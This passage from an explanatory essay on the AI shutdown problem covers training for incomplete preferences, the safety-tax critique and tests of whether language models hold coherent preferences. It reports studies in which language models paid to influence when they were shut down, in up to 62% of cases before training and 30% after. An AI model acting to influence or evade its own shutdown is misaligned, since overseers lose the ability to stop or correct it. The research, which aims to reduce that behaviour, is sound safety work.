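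He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning $50 to earning $40 in a two-hour run, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. If it paid $1 to delay shutdown, it would be $1 poorer in runs of either length and would get nothing it prefers in return.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents in grid worlds. They used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to vary them. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar task in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. According to the team's LessWrong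 summary, the results were:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training worked, but a model that gives something up to influence its shutdown 30% of the time is not yet neutral about shutdown. Varied choices also don't prove that a model has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent might vary its choices.

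Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. The reinforcement learning agents of 2026 were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm. But the team measures usefulness separately for each length of run, so its measure doesn't count work lost because an agent chose a short run.

Thorstad also suggests that an agent's preferences could depend on what people ask of it. His example is his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a formal version, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over every other task. This violates continuity, because no amount of success at the task can make up for even a tiny probability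 of evading shutdown.

### The preferences of language models

Experiments on whether language models have coherent preferences have produced conflicting results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, which the team interpreted as a sign of emerging completeness. Fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences formed cycles.

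*Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a more demanding test that resembles Thornley's extra dollar. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome becomes more attractive.

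Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step series passed, but the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly. A model can therefore prefer A to another outcome S, S to an improved A, and the improved A to A. A money pump exploits this cycle.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. When the models could reason first, these rates rose to 58.6% and 74.3%.

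Some of these failures may be gaps, since a model with no preference between S and either version of A could choose arbitrarily each time. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually chose decisively, but they ran every trial with the models' randomness set to zero, so a model would tend to repeat an arbitrary choice. The scores were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree deeply and gaps seem likely. The test is also strict enough that one small dip fails a whole series. The models only stated choices between descriptions, so neither study shows that anyone could take money from them.

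### What is proved and what is assumed

The proofs in this dispute are compatible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Shah's construction and Thornley's result about the rule for past choices are all correct. A further proof from 2026 shows that maximising expected utility doesn't always protect an agent from dominated choices either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity* concern Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. His axioms allow an infinite list of possible states that each have probability zero, even though one of them is certain to occur.

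Suppose one option pays nothing and another pays 1/n dollars in state n. Only finitely many states pay more than a cent, and together they have probability zero, so the second option's expected value is at most a cent. The same reasoning works for any smaller amount, so the expected value is zero. A maximiser could therefore choose the first option, although the second is better in every state. This matters little for a machine that distinguishes only finitely many states, but it means that maximising expected utility and avoiding dominated options are different properties.

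Two premises remain in dispute: that an AI's preferences concern how the world ends up, and that they are complete. As with Birnbaum's theorem, people can accept the derivation and reject a premise. But AI developers can influence whether these premises are true of their systems, whereas Birnbaum's readers were deciding which principles to accept. An ordinary reward pushes an AI towards a complete ranking because it gives every result a number, while the reward that Thornley's and Cullen's teams used pushes it away from one.

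Researchers could test how far either kind of training works in a very capable AI by offering a model real swaps, like those with the egg and the album, with and without a record of what it had turned down. They could then train it for a long time on tasks where gaps hurt its performance and repeat the test. Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests that the gaps would close, while Thornley's proposal depends on their staying open.
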